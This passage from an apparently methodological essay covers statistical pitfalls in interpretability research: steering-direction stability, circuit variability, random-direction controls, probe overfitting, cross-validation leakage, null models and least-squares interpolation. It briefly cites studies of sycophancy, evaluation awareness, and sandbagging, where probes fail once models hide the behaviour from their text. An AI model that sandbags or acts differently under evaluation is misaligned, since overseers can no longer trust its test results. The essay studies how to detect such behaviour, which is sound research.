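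The paper compares its split-half cosine of 0.82 with a cosine of 0.01 for the random direction. The gap is so large that the choice of baseline hardly matters, but it would matter for a cosine of 0.2. In pure noise, the cosine between two halves has a standard deviation of about 0.016 if the noise is spread equally over 4,096 dimensions, and about 0.32 if it is spread over only ten. Repeating the split-half calculation with the signs of the pair differences randomly flipped gives the right baseline in both cases.

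A common alternative is to bootstrap over whole pairs, recomputing the direction from each resample and comparing it with the original. As in the convergence studies, the resulting cosines are too high because the two directions are computed from overlapping data. Even when the pair differences are pure noise in many dimensions, a resampled direction has a cosine of about 0.72 with the original. With R = 24 the cosine is about 0.79, while the real accuracy is 0.58. The 0.79 is therefore a poor measure of stability, since it mostly reflects the overlap.

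The bootstrap is better suited to checking conclusions that depend on the direction. For example, the researcher can score a fixed set of new conversations with each resampled direction and see how often their ranking changes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a bootstrap to measure the effect of removing a direction, resampling questions rather than the five conversations built on each one.

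None of these checks can detect an error that all the pairs share. The 16 pairs used by Heidari and Memarian's team all contrast the same two opening phrases, so the directions estimated from both halves would include whatever effect those words have on the activations. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts and found that they gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, although the directions steered the model about equally well. Adding pairs from one template brings the estimate closer to that template's direction. A researcher who wants a direction for evaluation awareness in general should therefore leave out one template at a time, as well as one half of the pairs.

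### Circuits change more than averages do

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for most of some behaviour. To find one, researchers score each connection by how much the output changes when they replace that connection's value with its value from an altered prompt. They then average the scores over many inputs and keep the highest-scoring connections.

Selecting connections with a cut-off makes a circuit less stable than the average scores it is based on. If a score's standard deviation across inputs equals its mean, 12 inputs give a standard error of 29% of the mean. This is precise enough to tell a strong connection from a weak one, but a connection near the cut-off may be included in the circuit from one sample and left out of the circuit from the next.

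In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this in three small models on three standard tasks. In GPT-2 small, the exact scores of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They then drew 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs, repeated the whole search on each, and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

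The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 connections share about 14. The search settings sometimes mattered even more. In one task, changing how the search averaged the scores and replaced the values produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

Paraphrasing the prompts gave an index of 0.80, and newly generated datasets gave 0.79. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. This explains the result for paraphrases but not for the new datasets, which also contain sampling noise and should agree no better than bootstrap samples of the same size. The new datasets may have been larger or less varied than the bootstrap samples.

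They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits have six connections each and share five, the index is 5/7 = 0.71. Several of the circuits they found had between three and seven connections, so it would help to report how often each connection appears as well as the average index.

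### Comparing a direction with random ones

A direction can be stable and still do nothing special when a researcher steers with it. The usual check is to repeat the experiment with B random directions. If k of them have an effect at least as large as the tested direction, the p-value is

(k + 1)/(B + 1)

and the smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1). *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500 random directions, which allow a p-value of 0.002. With 20, the limit is 1/21 = 0.048. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which compares classifiers with 20 versions trained on shuffled labels, points out that p ≤ 0.05 then requires beating all 20. If five of 20 controls match the tested direction, p is 6/21 = 0.29.

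Using too few random controls reduces the test's power. If a direction has a larger effect than 97% of random directions, it reaches p ≤ 0.05 about 54% of the time with 20 controls, where it must beat all of them, and about 82% of the time with 99. Extra controls take computing time but no new conversations, so there is rarely a good reason to stop at 20. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 20 controls of each of three kinds and treats the comparison with their 97.5th percentile as descriptive, which is sensible because an exact test at that level needs at least 39.

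With only eight random directions, the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.11. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) avoids this limit by assuming that the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution. It counts an effect only if the effect is more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean of the random directions' effects, a threshold taken from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. This threshold is strict, but eight directions are too few to check whether the effects are normally distributed.

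Comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one is not enough, because a random direction usually has some effect too. In the story-writing experiment by Jung and colleagues, a random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at the second-highest strength, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.007. The chosen direction still raised the share by 23.7 points more than the random one. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested steering on models used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Several directions seemed to improve the results, but their effects were within the range of those from 20 random directions.

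The p-value covers only the choice of direction. With 12 conversations and 500 control directions, a p-value of 0.002 shows that the direction has an unusual effect on those 12 conversations. The researcher needs a test across conversations to find out whether the effect would appear in others.

How random control directions are sampled matters as much as how many there are. In thousands of dimensions, isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, are almost perpendicular to any given axis. If activations vary mostly along a few axes, isotropic controls have only small components along them, and almost any direction along those axes may have a larger effect than the controls.

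In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used 128 pairs to estimate a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, then compared three kinds of control for it. They scaled every direction so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The tested direction had an effect of 4.23.

| Control directions | Standard deviation of the cosine with the tested direction | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls with a larger effect |
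|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Average of the pair differences with random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The direction looks remarkable compared with isotropic controls, but its lead over directions within the main axes of variation is small. The comparison with sign-flipped averages gave p = 5/321 = 0.016, which missed the planned significance level of 0.01. An earlier attempt with 100 controls could not have reached that level, because the smallest possible p-value after correction for three comparisons was 3/101 = 0.03.

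The result for the sign-flipped averages does not show that the effect is unrelated to sycophancy. A quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the tested direction, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.8, so they were nearly the same direction. Luo and colleagues show that collecting more pairs would not necessarily fix this, because the spread of the cosines depends on how much of each pair difference lies along the mean direction and hardly at all on the number of pairs. Scaling the controls also discards the evidence in their lengths. When there is a real effect, an average of pair differences with random signs is normally much shorter than the real mean, and the sign-flip test on the whole vector relies on this difference in length.

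Isotropic controls behave differently when the researcher projects activations onto a direction without steering. A random direction then mostly picks up the axes with the largest variance, and it can predict an outcome as well as those axes do. Heidari and colleagues correlated their evaluation-awareness score with how strongly each response indicated that the model had recognised a test. They took the highest correlation over all layers for both their direction and a random baseline. Their direction did worse than the baseline in four of six models and slightly better in the other two (0.19 against 0.13, and 0.16 against 0.12). Without the baseline, a correlation of 0.19 over 1,000 prompts would have looked like clear evidence of a link.

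For either use, a researcher can make more demanding control directions by taking activations from a large set of unrelated text, subtracting their mean from each, and summing the results with random weights. These directions vary along the same axes as ordinary activations, and computing them does not require inverting a covariance matrix. Reporting each control's cosine with the tested direction shows readers whether the control was a real alternative or nearly the same vector.

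## Training and checking a classifier with fewer examples than dimensions

A linear classifier, often called a probe, can learn to label all 24 conversations in the running example correctly even if the two conditions do not differ. The only useful measure is its accuracy on conversations left out of training, and that accuracy is easy to miscalculate with so few conversations.

### Why perfect training accuracy means nothing

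A straight line can separate three points in a plane into two classes however they are labelled, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. With four points this can fail. For example, no line separates the classes if the points are the corners of a square and each class is a pair of opposite corners.

In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points under every possible labelling, provided the points are in general position. In a plane, this means that no three lie on a line. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes general position as a weak condition, and independent noise in every coordinate is enough to satisfy it. With d = 4,096, a linear classifier can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 conversations.

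In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of N points a flat boundary can separate. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the count is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. Cover's own formula stops at d − 1 because it only allows boundaries through the origin. Classifiers usually add a constant to the weighted sum, which lets the boundary lie away from the origin and acts as an extra dimension.

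Dividing the count by 2ᴺ gives the share of labellings that are separable. For boundaries through the origin, *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) shows that this share is exactly half at N = 2d, which is 8,192 points here. With a constant, the half-way point is 8,194, and the share falls sharply around it, from 98.5% at 8,000 points to 1.2% at 8,400. Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions*, prove a similarly sharp transition for random labellings of normally distributed points. A classifier could fit practically any labelling of 6,000 conversations, so having more examples than dimensions is not enough to make training accuracy informative.

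If the points lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces d. Even if the 24 activation vectors varied in only ten dimensions, 34% of random labellings would be separable.

The fit can look even better than perfect accuracy suggests. When d is at least N − 1, there is a direction on which all training examples of a class have the same projection, because setting the weighted sum to 1 for one class and −1 for the other gives N equations with d + 1 unknowns. This is called data piling. According to *Sparse Distance Weighted Discrimination* (2015), Marron, Todd and Ahn noticed in 2007 that many training points lay on two planes parallel to the boundary of a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Ahn and Marron (2010) showed that complete piling is possible, according to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using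 the KKT Conditions* (2017).

Suppose the activations from the 24 conversations are pure noise, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. A data-piling direction can project all 12 conversations from one condition onto a single value and the 12 from the other onto another value about 26 standard deviations away. New conversations from both conditions would scatter around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 1. A plot of only the training projections would therefore look like strong evidence of a difference that doesn't exist.

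Separable training data are common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a boundary with no training errors in six datasets at 28 layers each, and found such a boundary in 152 of the 168 combinations. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of factual claims, to all 28 for a sarcasm dataset. They call this a diagnostic signal rather than a certificate, because the search sometimes failed to converge. But a boundary with no errors proves separability, and a failed search doesn't rule it out, so 152 is probably an undercount. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how much of the separability comes from the number of dimensions alone.

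A classifier can have perfect training accuracy and almost any accuracy on new conversations. Suppose the true difference between conditions has length 2 and each conversation has noise of variance 1 in all 4,096 coordinates. The best possible classifier would be right 84% of the time, but one that uses the difference in means from 12 conversations per condition would be right only about 53% of the time. If the noise and the difference were confined to the same ten coordinates, the difference-in-means classifier would be right about 80% of the time.

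### Keeping related conversations in the same fold

In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for every fold. Turns from the same conversation have to stay in the same fold, and so do conversations written from the same template. Otherwise the classifier can reproduce the label that the template had in training. This raises accuracy if all versions of the template have the same label, and lowers it if they have opposite labels, as the two conversations in a matched pair do.

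Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, seem to have run into the second case. They gave nine vision-language models 1,000 questions about images, once with the real image and once with a black one, and trained probes to tell the two apart. At the best layer, accuracy was at least 99% in every model. At the first layer of one model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it was 19%, which they describe as chance.

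The first layer's accuracy of 19%, where chance would be 50%, is probably a sign that cross-validation split up matched pairs of examples. This model brings in the image only at certain later layers, so the first layer's activations at the chosen text token should be the same for both images. Every test example then has an identical twin with the opposite label. If the five folds did not keep twins together, about 80% of test examples had their twin in the training data, and a classifier that had memorised the twin would get them wrong. If it guessed the rest, its accuracy would be about 10%. Split pairs don't undermine the high accuracy at later layers, because they would have lowered that too.

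Gao and colleagues tested the effect of grouping on CounterFact by keeping all claims about the same subject in the same part of the data. Averaged over six models, their probe's accuracy at its best layer rose from 84.3% to 85.8% with grouping, and that of xRFM, a more elaborate classifier, rose from 82.3% to 85.8%. Their probe's lead over xRFM fell from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01. If the dataset contains a true and a false claim about each subject, splitting the data without grouping can separate the two, which would explain why accuracy was lower without it.

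Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one conversation at a time, can give accuracy below chance even when the conversations are independent. With 12 conversations per condition, removing one leaves 11 from its condition and 12 from the other, so a classifier that always predicts the more common training label is wrong every time. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that the average training label is perfectly negatively correlated with the held-out label. A dummy model can use this correlation to get a perfect area under the ROC curve.

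Ordinary classifiers can also score below chance in leave-one-out testing. One simple classifier assigns each conversation to the condition whose training mean is closer. On pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with 12 conversations per condition, its leave-one-out accuracy averages about 28%, where chance is 50%. Holding out a conversation leaves 11 in its own condition and 12 in the other. The mean of 11 is noisier, so it is usually further from the held-out conversation, and the classifier usually picks the wrong condition.

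Leaving out one matched pair at a time keeps the training data balanced, with 11 conversations from each condition, and ensures that they never include the test conversation's partner. If several pairs share a template, they all have to be left out together.

With paired conversations, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Suppose that along the probe's direction the conditions differ by 1 on average, scenarios vary with a standard deviation of 2, and each conversation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time would be right about 60% of the time. One that sees both and picks the one that mentions an evaluator would be right about 92% of the time, because the two conversations share a scenario and its effect cancels. The lower figure applies to a monitor that has to judge single conversations.

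### How precise an accuracy is

Suppose a classifier trained on other data labels 17 of 20 independent test conversations correctly. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval from 69% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of test conversations and z is 1.96. Here it runs from 64% to 95%.

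Normal-approximation intervals miss the true value too often, and the impossible upper limit is a sign of this more serious problem. If the true accuracy is 85% and n = 20, the 95% interval contains it only about 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the Wilson interval. The normal-approximation interval misses 85% when all 20 answers are correct, because the standard error is then zero, and when 19 are correct, because the interval then starts just above 85%. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals are also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieve. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

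Classifying 17 of 20 test conversations correctly is strong evidence that the classifier beats guessing (one-sided exact p = 0.001), but 20 conversations are too few to tell whether it is mediocre or excellent. To estimate an accuracy of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, the researcher would need roughly 200 test conversations.

These calculations assume that the classifier was fixed before the test. Cross-validated predictions are not independent, for the same reason that leave-one-out projections are not. Suppose the researcher leaves out one of the 12 pairs at a time and uses the mean difference of the other 11 to decide which member mentions an evaluator. If the data are pure noise in thousands of dimensions, the classifier gets at least 10 pairs right about 6% of the time, whereas the binomial distribution, which assumes independent predictions, gives 1.9%.

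### Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels

A permutation test avoids the assumption of independence. The researcher repeats the whole analysis with rearranged labels, as in the sign-flip test with a learned direction, and uses cross-validated accuracy as the statistic. To rearrange the labels, the researcher swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs if the data are matched, or shuffles labels across whole conversations if the groups are separate.

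The classifier's accuracy is compared with the accuracies from the shuffled runs rather than with 50%, because if leave-one-out pushes accuracy below chance, or shared training data make it more variable, the same happens in the shuffled runs.

Each repetition of a permutation test has to include the tuning, including the choice of layer. Suppose a researcher tests probes from 32 layers on 20 conversations and reports the best one. If the layers were independent and the data contained no signal, the best probe would still classify at least 15 conversations correctly almost half the time. Shuffling labels only at the winning layer would not correct for this selection. If the researcher also tunes a penalty, the tuning should use only the training folds, usually through a second cross-validation inside them. Each repetition of the permutation test then reruns both the inner and outer cross-validation.

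With 12 pairs, the researcher can usually run all 4,096 label swaps, because many linear classifiers, like the mean direction, need only a table of dot products between examples.

### What other null models test

A significant permutation test shows that the activations predict the label in conversations like these. It does not show why. Other null models address other questions:

| Null model | What the researcher randomises | What it means if the real result is better |
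|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The label of each conversation or pair | The activations predict the label |
| Control task | One label per word or template, used wherever it appears | The classifier does more than recognise repeated items |
| Randomised network | All the weights of the model | Training made the label easier to predict |
| Randomised layers | All the weights except the token embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |

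Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a classifier to predict the labels. Ordinary label shuffling leaves nothing to learn, but a classifier can learn a control task by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied this to 25 language models. One set of probes predicted a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero at all depths. Another set predicted grammatical features such as tense, with similar accuracy but a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. The low selectivity for dictionary forms is unsurprising, since predicting them is largely a matter of recognising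 the word. Li and Subramani also point out that this task has many more possible answers, which could explain part of the gap.

For conversations, the equivalent control task is to give each template a random label, then train and test on different rewordings. High accuracy shows that the classifier can recognise templates, so a split that puts rewordings of one template in both the training and test sets is unsafe. If each template stays in one fold, accuracy on the control task should be close to chance.

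*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* re-examined three common kinds of probing result, using 100 randomised networks for each. One experiment averaged the activations for each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews at every layer of BERT, a small language model, and trained probes to predict whether the review was positive. With ten-fold cross-validation, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on randomised networks. At the 0.05 level, this means that at least five of the 100 randomised networks did as well at each layer. The effect relative to randomised networks grew in later layers.

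Random networks can do well because each word still has its own random vector, so the average over a sentence reflects which words it contains. The probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews without relying on the network's training. Its accuracy applies to new sentences, so this differs from overfitting.

A second experiment used probes to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, so every layer appeared to contain the information, but only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on randomised networks.

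The third experiment used probes on pythia-160m, another small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model first looks up for each token. The embeddings alone gave an R², the share of variance explained, of about 0.45. The randomised layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the randomised networks. This number is large partly because R² varied little between the randomised networks, so it is not a good measure of how much the trained layers improved the prediction.

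A result can be no better than the null even when the information is present. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of parts of speech. A probe can often read them from the token embeddings, and they survive a pass through random layers, so the trained layers did not need to compute them. This matters to a researcher who claims that the model has learned to represent sentiment, but it may not matter to one who only wants a monitor.

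The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a null model that takes little compute. They are useful for testing claims about individual coordinates, but of little use for most linear probes. If the classifier penalises only the length of the weight vector and does not rescale individual coordinates, rotating the activations rotates the weights with them and leaves every prediction unchanged.

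None of these null models can detect a probe that relies on obvious clues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes meant to detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing the text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the area under the ROC curve by 8 to 38 points. For models trained to sandbag without ever mentioning it, the area was 0.51, almost chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. In the running example, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy on new pairs by detecting the word "evaluator". Comparing it with a second classifier trained on word counts from the same conversations would show how much the activations add.

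Hong and Quan found that their probes could almost always distinguish a black image from a real one. They conclude only that the activations contain information about the missing image, and do not claim that the models use it. The same nine models answered questions about the black image as if they could see something, at rates ranging from 1.1% to 99.4%.

### Choosing a classifier when examples are few

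Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

where x is an activation vector and y is 1 for one condition and −1 for the other. If the training data are separable, no finite solution exists. Doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss, so the weights grow until the software stops, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 even for pure noise.

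Adding a ridge penalty of (λ/2)|w|² solves this, but the choice of λ also affects the direction of w. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches that of the support vector machine, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. With a very large λ and equal numbers in each condition, it becomes the difference in means, to which every example contributes equally.

Gao and colleagues compared three such classifiers on six models and six datasets:

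| Classifier | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a tuned ridge penalty | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Logistic regression with a preset penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Difference in means | 82.7% | 74.7% |

Tuning the penalty clearly helped logistic regression. The difference in means was at a disadvantage because it used raw activations, in which a few high-variance coordinates can dominate, while both logistic classifiers first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. Even so, on the hardest dataset, the difference in means was more accurate than logistic regression with the preset penalty in all six models. Its directions were also more stable on average than those of either logistic classifier across repeated fits that each left out 20% of the data.

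These results may not apply to a dozen pairs of conversations. Gao and colleagues set aside 16% of each dataset to tune the penalty, λ. With 24 conversations, that would be about four. Accuracy on four conversations can take only five values, so the choice of λ would depend mostly on noise.

They also argue that accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of examples to dimensions rather than on the number of examples. But within each comparison they varied only the number of examples, so the ratio rose with it and the effects of the two can't be separated. They report the penalty that gave the best agreement with their prediction, which makes the agreement look better than it is.

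The choice of classifier hardly matters when noise is spread evenly over thousands of coordinates. For 24 conversations in 4,096 dimensions, the difference in means and the data-piling direction then have a cosine of about 0.997. The choice does matter when a few directions have most of the variance, because a weakly penalised classifier can rely on directions in which the training examples barely vary. A dozen pairs are too few to show whether new conversations also vary little in those directions.

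For a dozen pairs, I would use the difference in means, or a classifier with a large ridge penalty fixed in advance. If a larger set of unlabelled conversations is available, the researcher can use it to rescale the coordinates first. Tuning the penalty is worthwhile once the validation data contain enough independent conversations to distinguish one penalty from another, probably at least a hundred.

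## Least-squares estimates when samples are fewer than dimensions

Like a linear classifier, least-squares regression uses a weighted sum of an activation vector's coordinates, but it predicts a number, such as a response's sycophancy rating, instead of a label. The weights are called coefficients. With 40 conversations and 4,096 coordinates, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce all 40 ratings exactly, so the set the software returns depends on its rule for choosing one as well as on the data.

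### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose activation vectors had only two coordinates and the researcher had one conversation, with the activation (2, 1) and a rating of 10. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ then have to satisfy

2b₁ + b₂ = 10

The coefficient pairs (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 10) all fit, as does (4 + t, 2 − 2t) for any number t. Changing t moves the coefficients along the direction (1, −2), which is perpendicular to the activation, so the prediction for this conversation stays at 10.

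The minimum-norm solution is the shortest pair that fits, (4, 2), which is a multiple of the activation vector. The data contain no information about the component along (1, −2), and the minimum-norm rule sets it to zero.

In the general case, the N activation vectors are the rows of a matrix X, and the outcomes form a list y. If no activation vector is a combination of the others, the minimum-norm solution is

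b̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

XXᵀ is the N × N matrix of dot products between activation vectors, and Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X. Researchers often get the minimum-norm solution without choosing it. NumPy's least-squares function returns it without a warning, and Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent also converges to it when the coefficients start at zero.

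The row space is the set of all weighted sums of the observed activation vectors. With N samples it has at most N dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution always lies in it. With 40 conversations, the 4,056 dimensions orthogonal to the row space are unobserved, so adding any vector in those dimensions to the coefficients leaves all 40 predictions unchanged.

### What the data determine

In the small example, every exact fit gives 2b₁ + b₂ = 10 and therefore 4b₁ + 2b₂ = 20. But b₁ can be any number, and so can b₁ + b₂, which equals 10 − b₁. In general, a weighted sum of the coefficients is estimable without further assumptions only if its weights lie in the row space.

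An individual coefficient is a weighted sum of the coefficients, with a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest. Those weights are almost never a linear combination of the 40 activation vectors, so the data do not determine any single coefficient, however large its estimate. A prediction for a new conversation uses the new activation vector as its weights, and the data almost never determine it either. The prediction may still be accurate, but only if the part of the new activation outside the row space has little effect on the outcome.

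The quantities that the data do determine add little to the raw observations. For example, the difference in mean activation between two groups of the 40 conversations lies in the row space. Every exact fit therefore predicts the same change in rating for that difference, equal to the difference between the two groups' mean ratings.

In-sample R², the R² on the training data, is always 1. It would be 1 even if the researcher replaced the ratings with random numbers, for the same reason that a classifier can fit any labelling. Adjusted R² is also 1, so it doesn't help.

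The residuals are also all zero, so they cannot be used to compute standard errors. The usual formula estimates the noise variance as the sum of squared residuals divided by N − d, which here is zero divided by −4,056. Bootstrap intervals are misleading because every resample draws from the same 40 activation vectors, so its minimum-norm solution stays in the same row space. The intervals therefore leave out all the uncertainty about the 4,056 unobserved dimensions.

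### The distance from the truth, and the error peak

Suppose the activations are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally and independently in all 4,096 dimensions, and the ratings contain no noise. The minimum-norm estimate is then the projection of the true coefficient vector onto a random 40-dimensional subspace. It keeps 40/4,096, or about 1%, of the true vector's squared length, so its cosine with the true vector is √(40/4,096) ≈ 0.10. The estimate fits the data perfectly but is about 84 degrees from the true vector. If half the variance in the ratings is noise, the cosine falls to about 0.07.

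Hastie and colleagues calculated how well the minimum-norm solution predicts new outcomes. Let γ be d/N, r² the squared length of the true coefficient vector and σ² the noise variance. For isotropic inputs with variance 1 in each coordinate and large N and d, the expected squared error is

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

This error is the squared distance from the best possible prediction, so it excludes the noise in the new rating. The first term for γ > 1 comes from the signal in the unobserved dimensions. The second comes from noise in the training ratings, which an exact fit reproduces. Always predicting the average rating would give an error of r².

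The table uses r² = 4 and σ² = 1. Its last column gives the error of ridge regression with the best penalty, computed from the standard formula for the same setting.

| Conversations | Error from missing signal | Error from fitted noise | Total error | Error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.96 | 0.01 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 2,048 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 4,000 | 0.09 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 1.60 |
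| 4,200 | 0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 1.52 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With 40 conversations, the regression is less than 1% better than always predicting the average. With 4,000, it is ten times worse than predicting the average, because the error peaks when the number of conversations, N, is close to the number of dimensions, d. At that point there is practically only one exact fit. Some combinations of coordinates barely vary in the sample, and the fit needs enormous coefficients on them to reproduce the noise. The error is lower when N is far below d, because many exact fits exist and the shortest one has small coefficients, and also when N is far above d, because the noise averages out.

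The same peak appears at any sample size, including the samples of fewer than 4,000 conversations that most researchers have. If a researcher reduces the activations to 38 components and then fits 40 conversations, the expected error is about 38 times the noise variance. With ten components, the error from noise is 0.34 times the noise variance.

A ridge penalty removes the peak in error but cannot replace missing information. It cuts the error from 41.8 to 1.6 at 4,000 conversations but makes almost no difference at 40. The minimum-norm solution also needs a strong enough signal. Hastie's team show that with isotropic inputs and N below d, it always has a larger error than predicting the average if r² is no larger than σ².

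### When an exact fit predicts well anyway

Real activations do not vary equally in all directions, which can make an exact fit far more useful. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 100 each, the other 4,086 have 0.01 each, and the rating depends only on the first ten. As before, those ten directions account for a variance of 4 in the ratings, and the noise variance is 1. The minimum-norm solution from 40 conversations then has an error of about 0.35, compared with 3.97 for isotropic inputs.

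The low-variance directions make this possible by acting like a ridge penalty. Together they add about 4,086 × 0.01 = 41 to each activation's dot product with itself, but almost nothing to the dot products between different conversations. Ridge regression with a penalty of 41 changes the table of dot products in the same way. The ten main directions each contribute around 40 × 100 = 4,000 across the sample, so the effective penalty shrinks their coefficients by only about 1%. Most of the noise goes into coefficients on the low-variance directions. New conversations hardly vary along those directions, so the noise adds only 0.007 to the error.

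Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out in general when an exact fit does little harm. With the variances λ₁, λ₂, … in decreasing order, they define an effective rank for the directions after the first k:

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

R_k equals the number of remaining directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller otherwise. Up to constant factors, the error from noise is σ²(k/N + N/R_k), where k is the number of high-variance directions. In the example, this is σ²(10/40 + 40/4,086) = 0.26σ². An exact fit is therefore accurate only if there are far fewer high-variance directions than N and far more low-variance directions than N. The total variance must also be small compared with N times the largest variance. If each low-variance direction had a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the effective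 penalty would be 4,086 and would shrink the main coefficients to less than half their true size.

The signal also has to lie in the high-variance directions. If the rating depended on the other 4,086 directions, 40 conversations would again recover about 1% of the signal. Lu and colleagues found concentrated variance in role averages, which suggests that the condition on variances may sometimes hold for language models. Whether an outcome depends on the main directions is a separate question for each outcome.

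A least-squares estimate can predict well even when its coefficients are wrong. In the favourable example, the estimated coefficient vector has a cosine of about 0.22 with the true one, because most of its length is noise in the low-variance directions. This noise is harmless for prediction, but it would matter a great deal to a researcher who steered a model by adding the vector to its activations, because the size of the shift along each direction doesn't depend on how much activations normally vary there.

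The theory also assumes that the true relationship is linear. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, proved that without this assumption, the minimum-norm solution is in general biased and does not approach the best linear prediction. A researcher also cannot confirm from the training data alone that an exact fit predicts well. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) shows that any bound in a broad class of error bounds computed from the fitted model, if it is valid across many distributions, must be far too loose for some ordinary distribution. The researcher therefore has to test the predictions on new conversations.

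### A linear map from one turn to the next

Some researchers want to predict the whole next activation vector rather than a single rating, for example to learn whether a shift in a model's internal state fades or persists over a conversation. They can fit a linear map A from each turn's activation to the next and look for the answer in its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the map stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks by 10% per turn, one with an eigenvalue of 1 persists, and one with an eigenvalue above 1 grows.

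Ten conversations of 20 turns each give 190 transitions between 4,096-dimensional activations. If the columns of H are the 190 current activations and the columns of H′ are the activations that follow them, the minimum-norm least-squares map is A = H′H⁺, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. This map fits all 190 transitions exactly if the current activations are linearly independent. But its rank is at most 190, so at least 3,906 of its 4,096 eigenvalues are zero by construction. Taken literally, these zeros mean that any disturbance within a 3,906-dimensional subspace vanishes in one turn, which nobody has observed.

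A different penalty gives the opposite conclusion. Ridge regression normally penalises the distance between the map and zero. The researcher could instead penalise its distance from the identity map, which leaves every activation unchanged:

towards zero: A = H′Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

towards the identity: A = I + (H′ − H)Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

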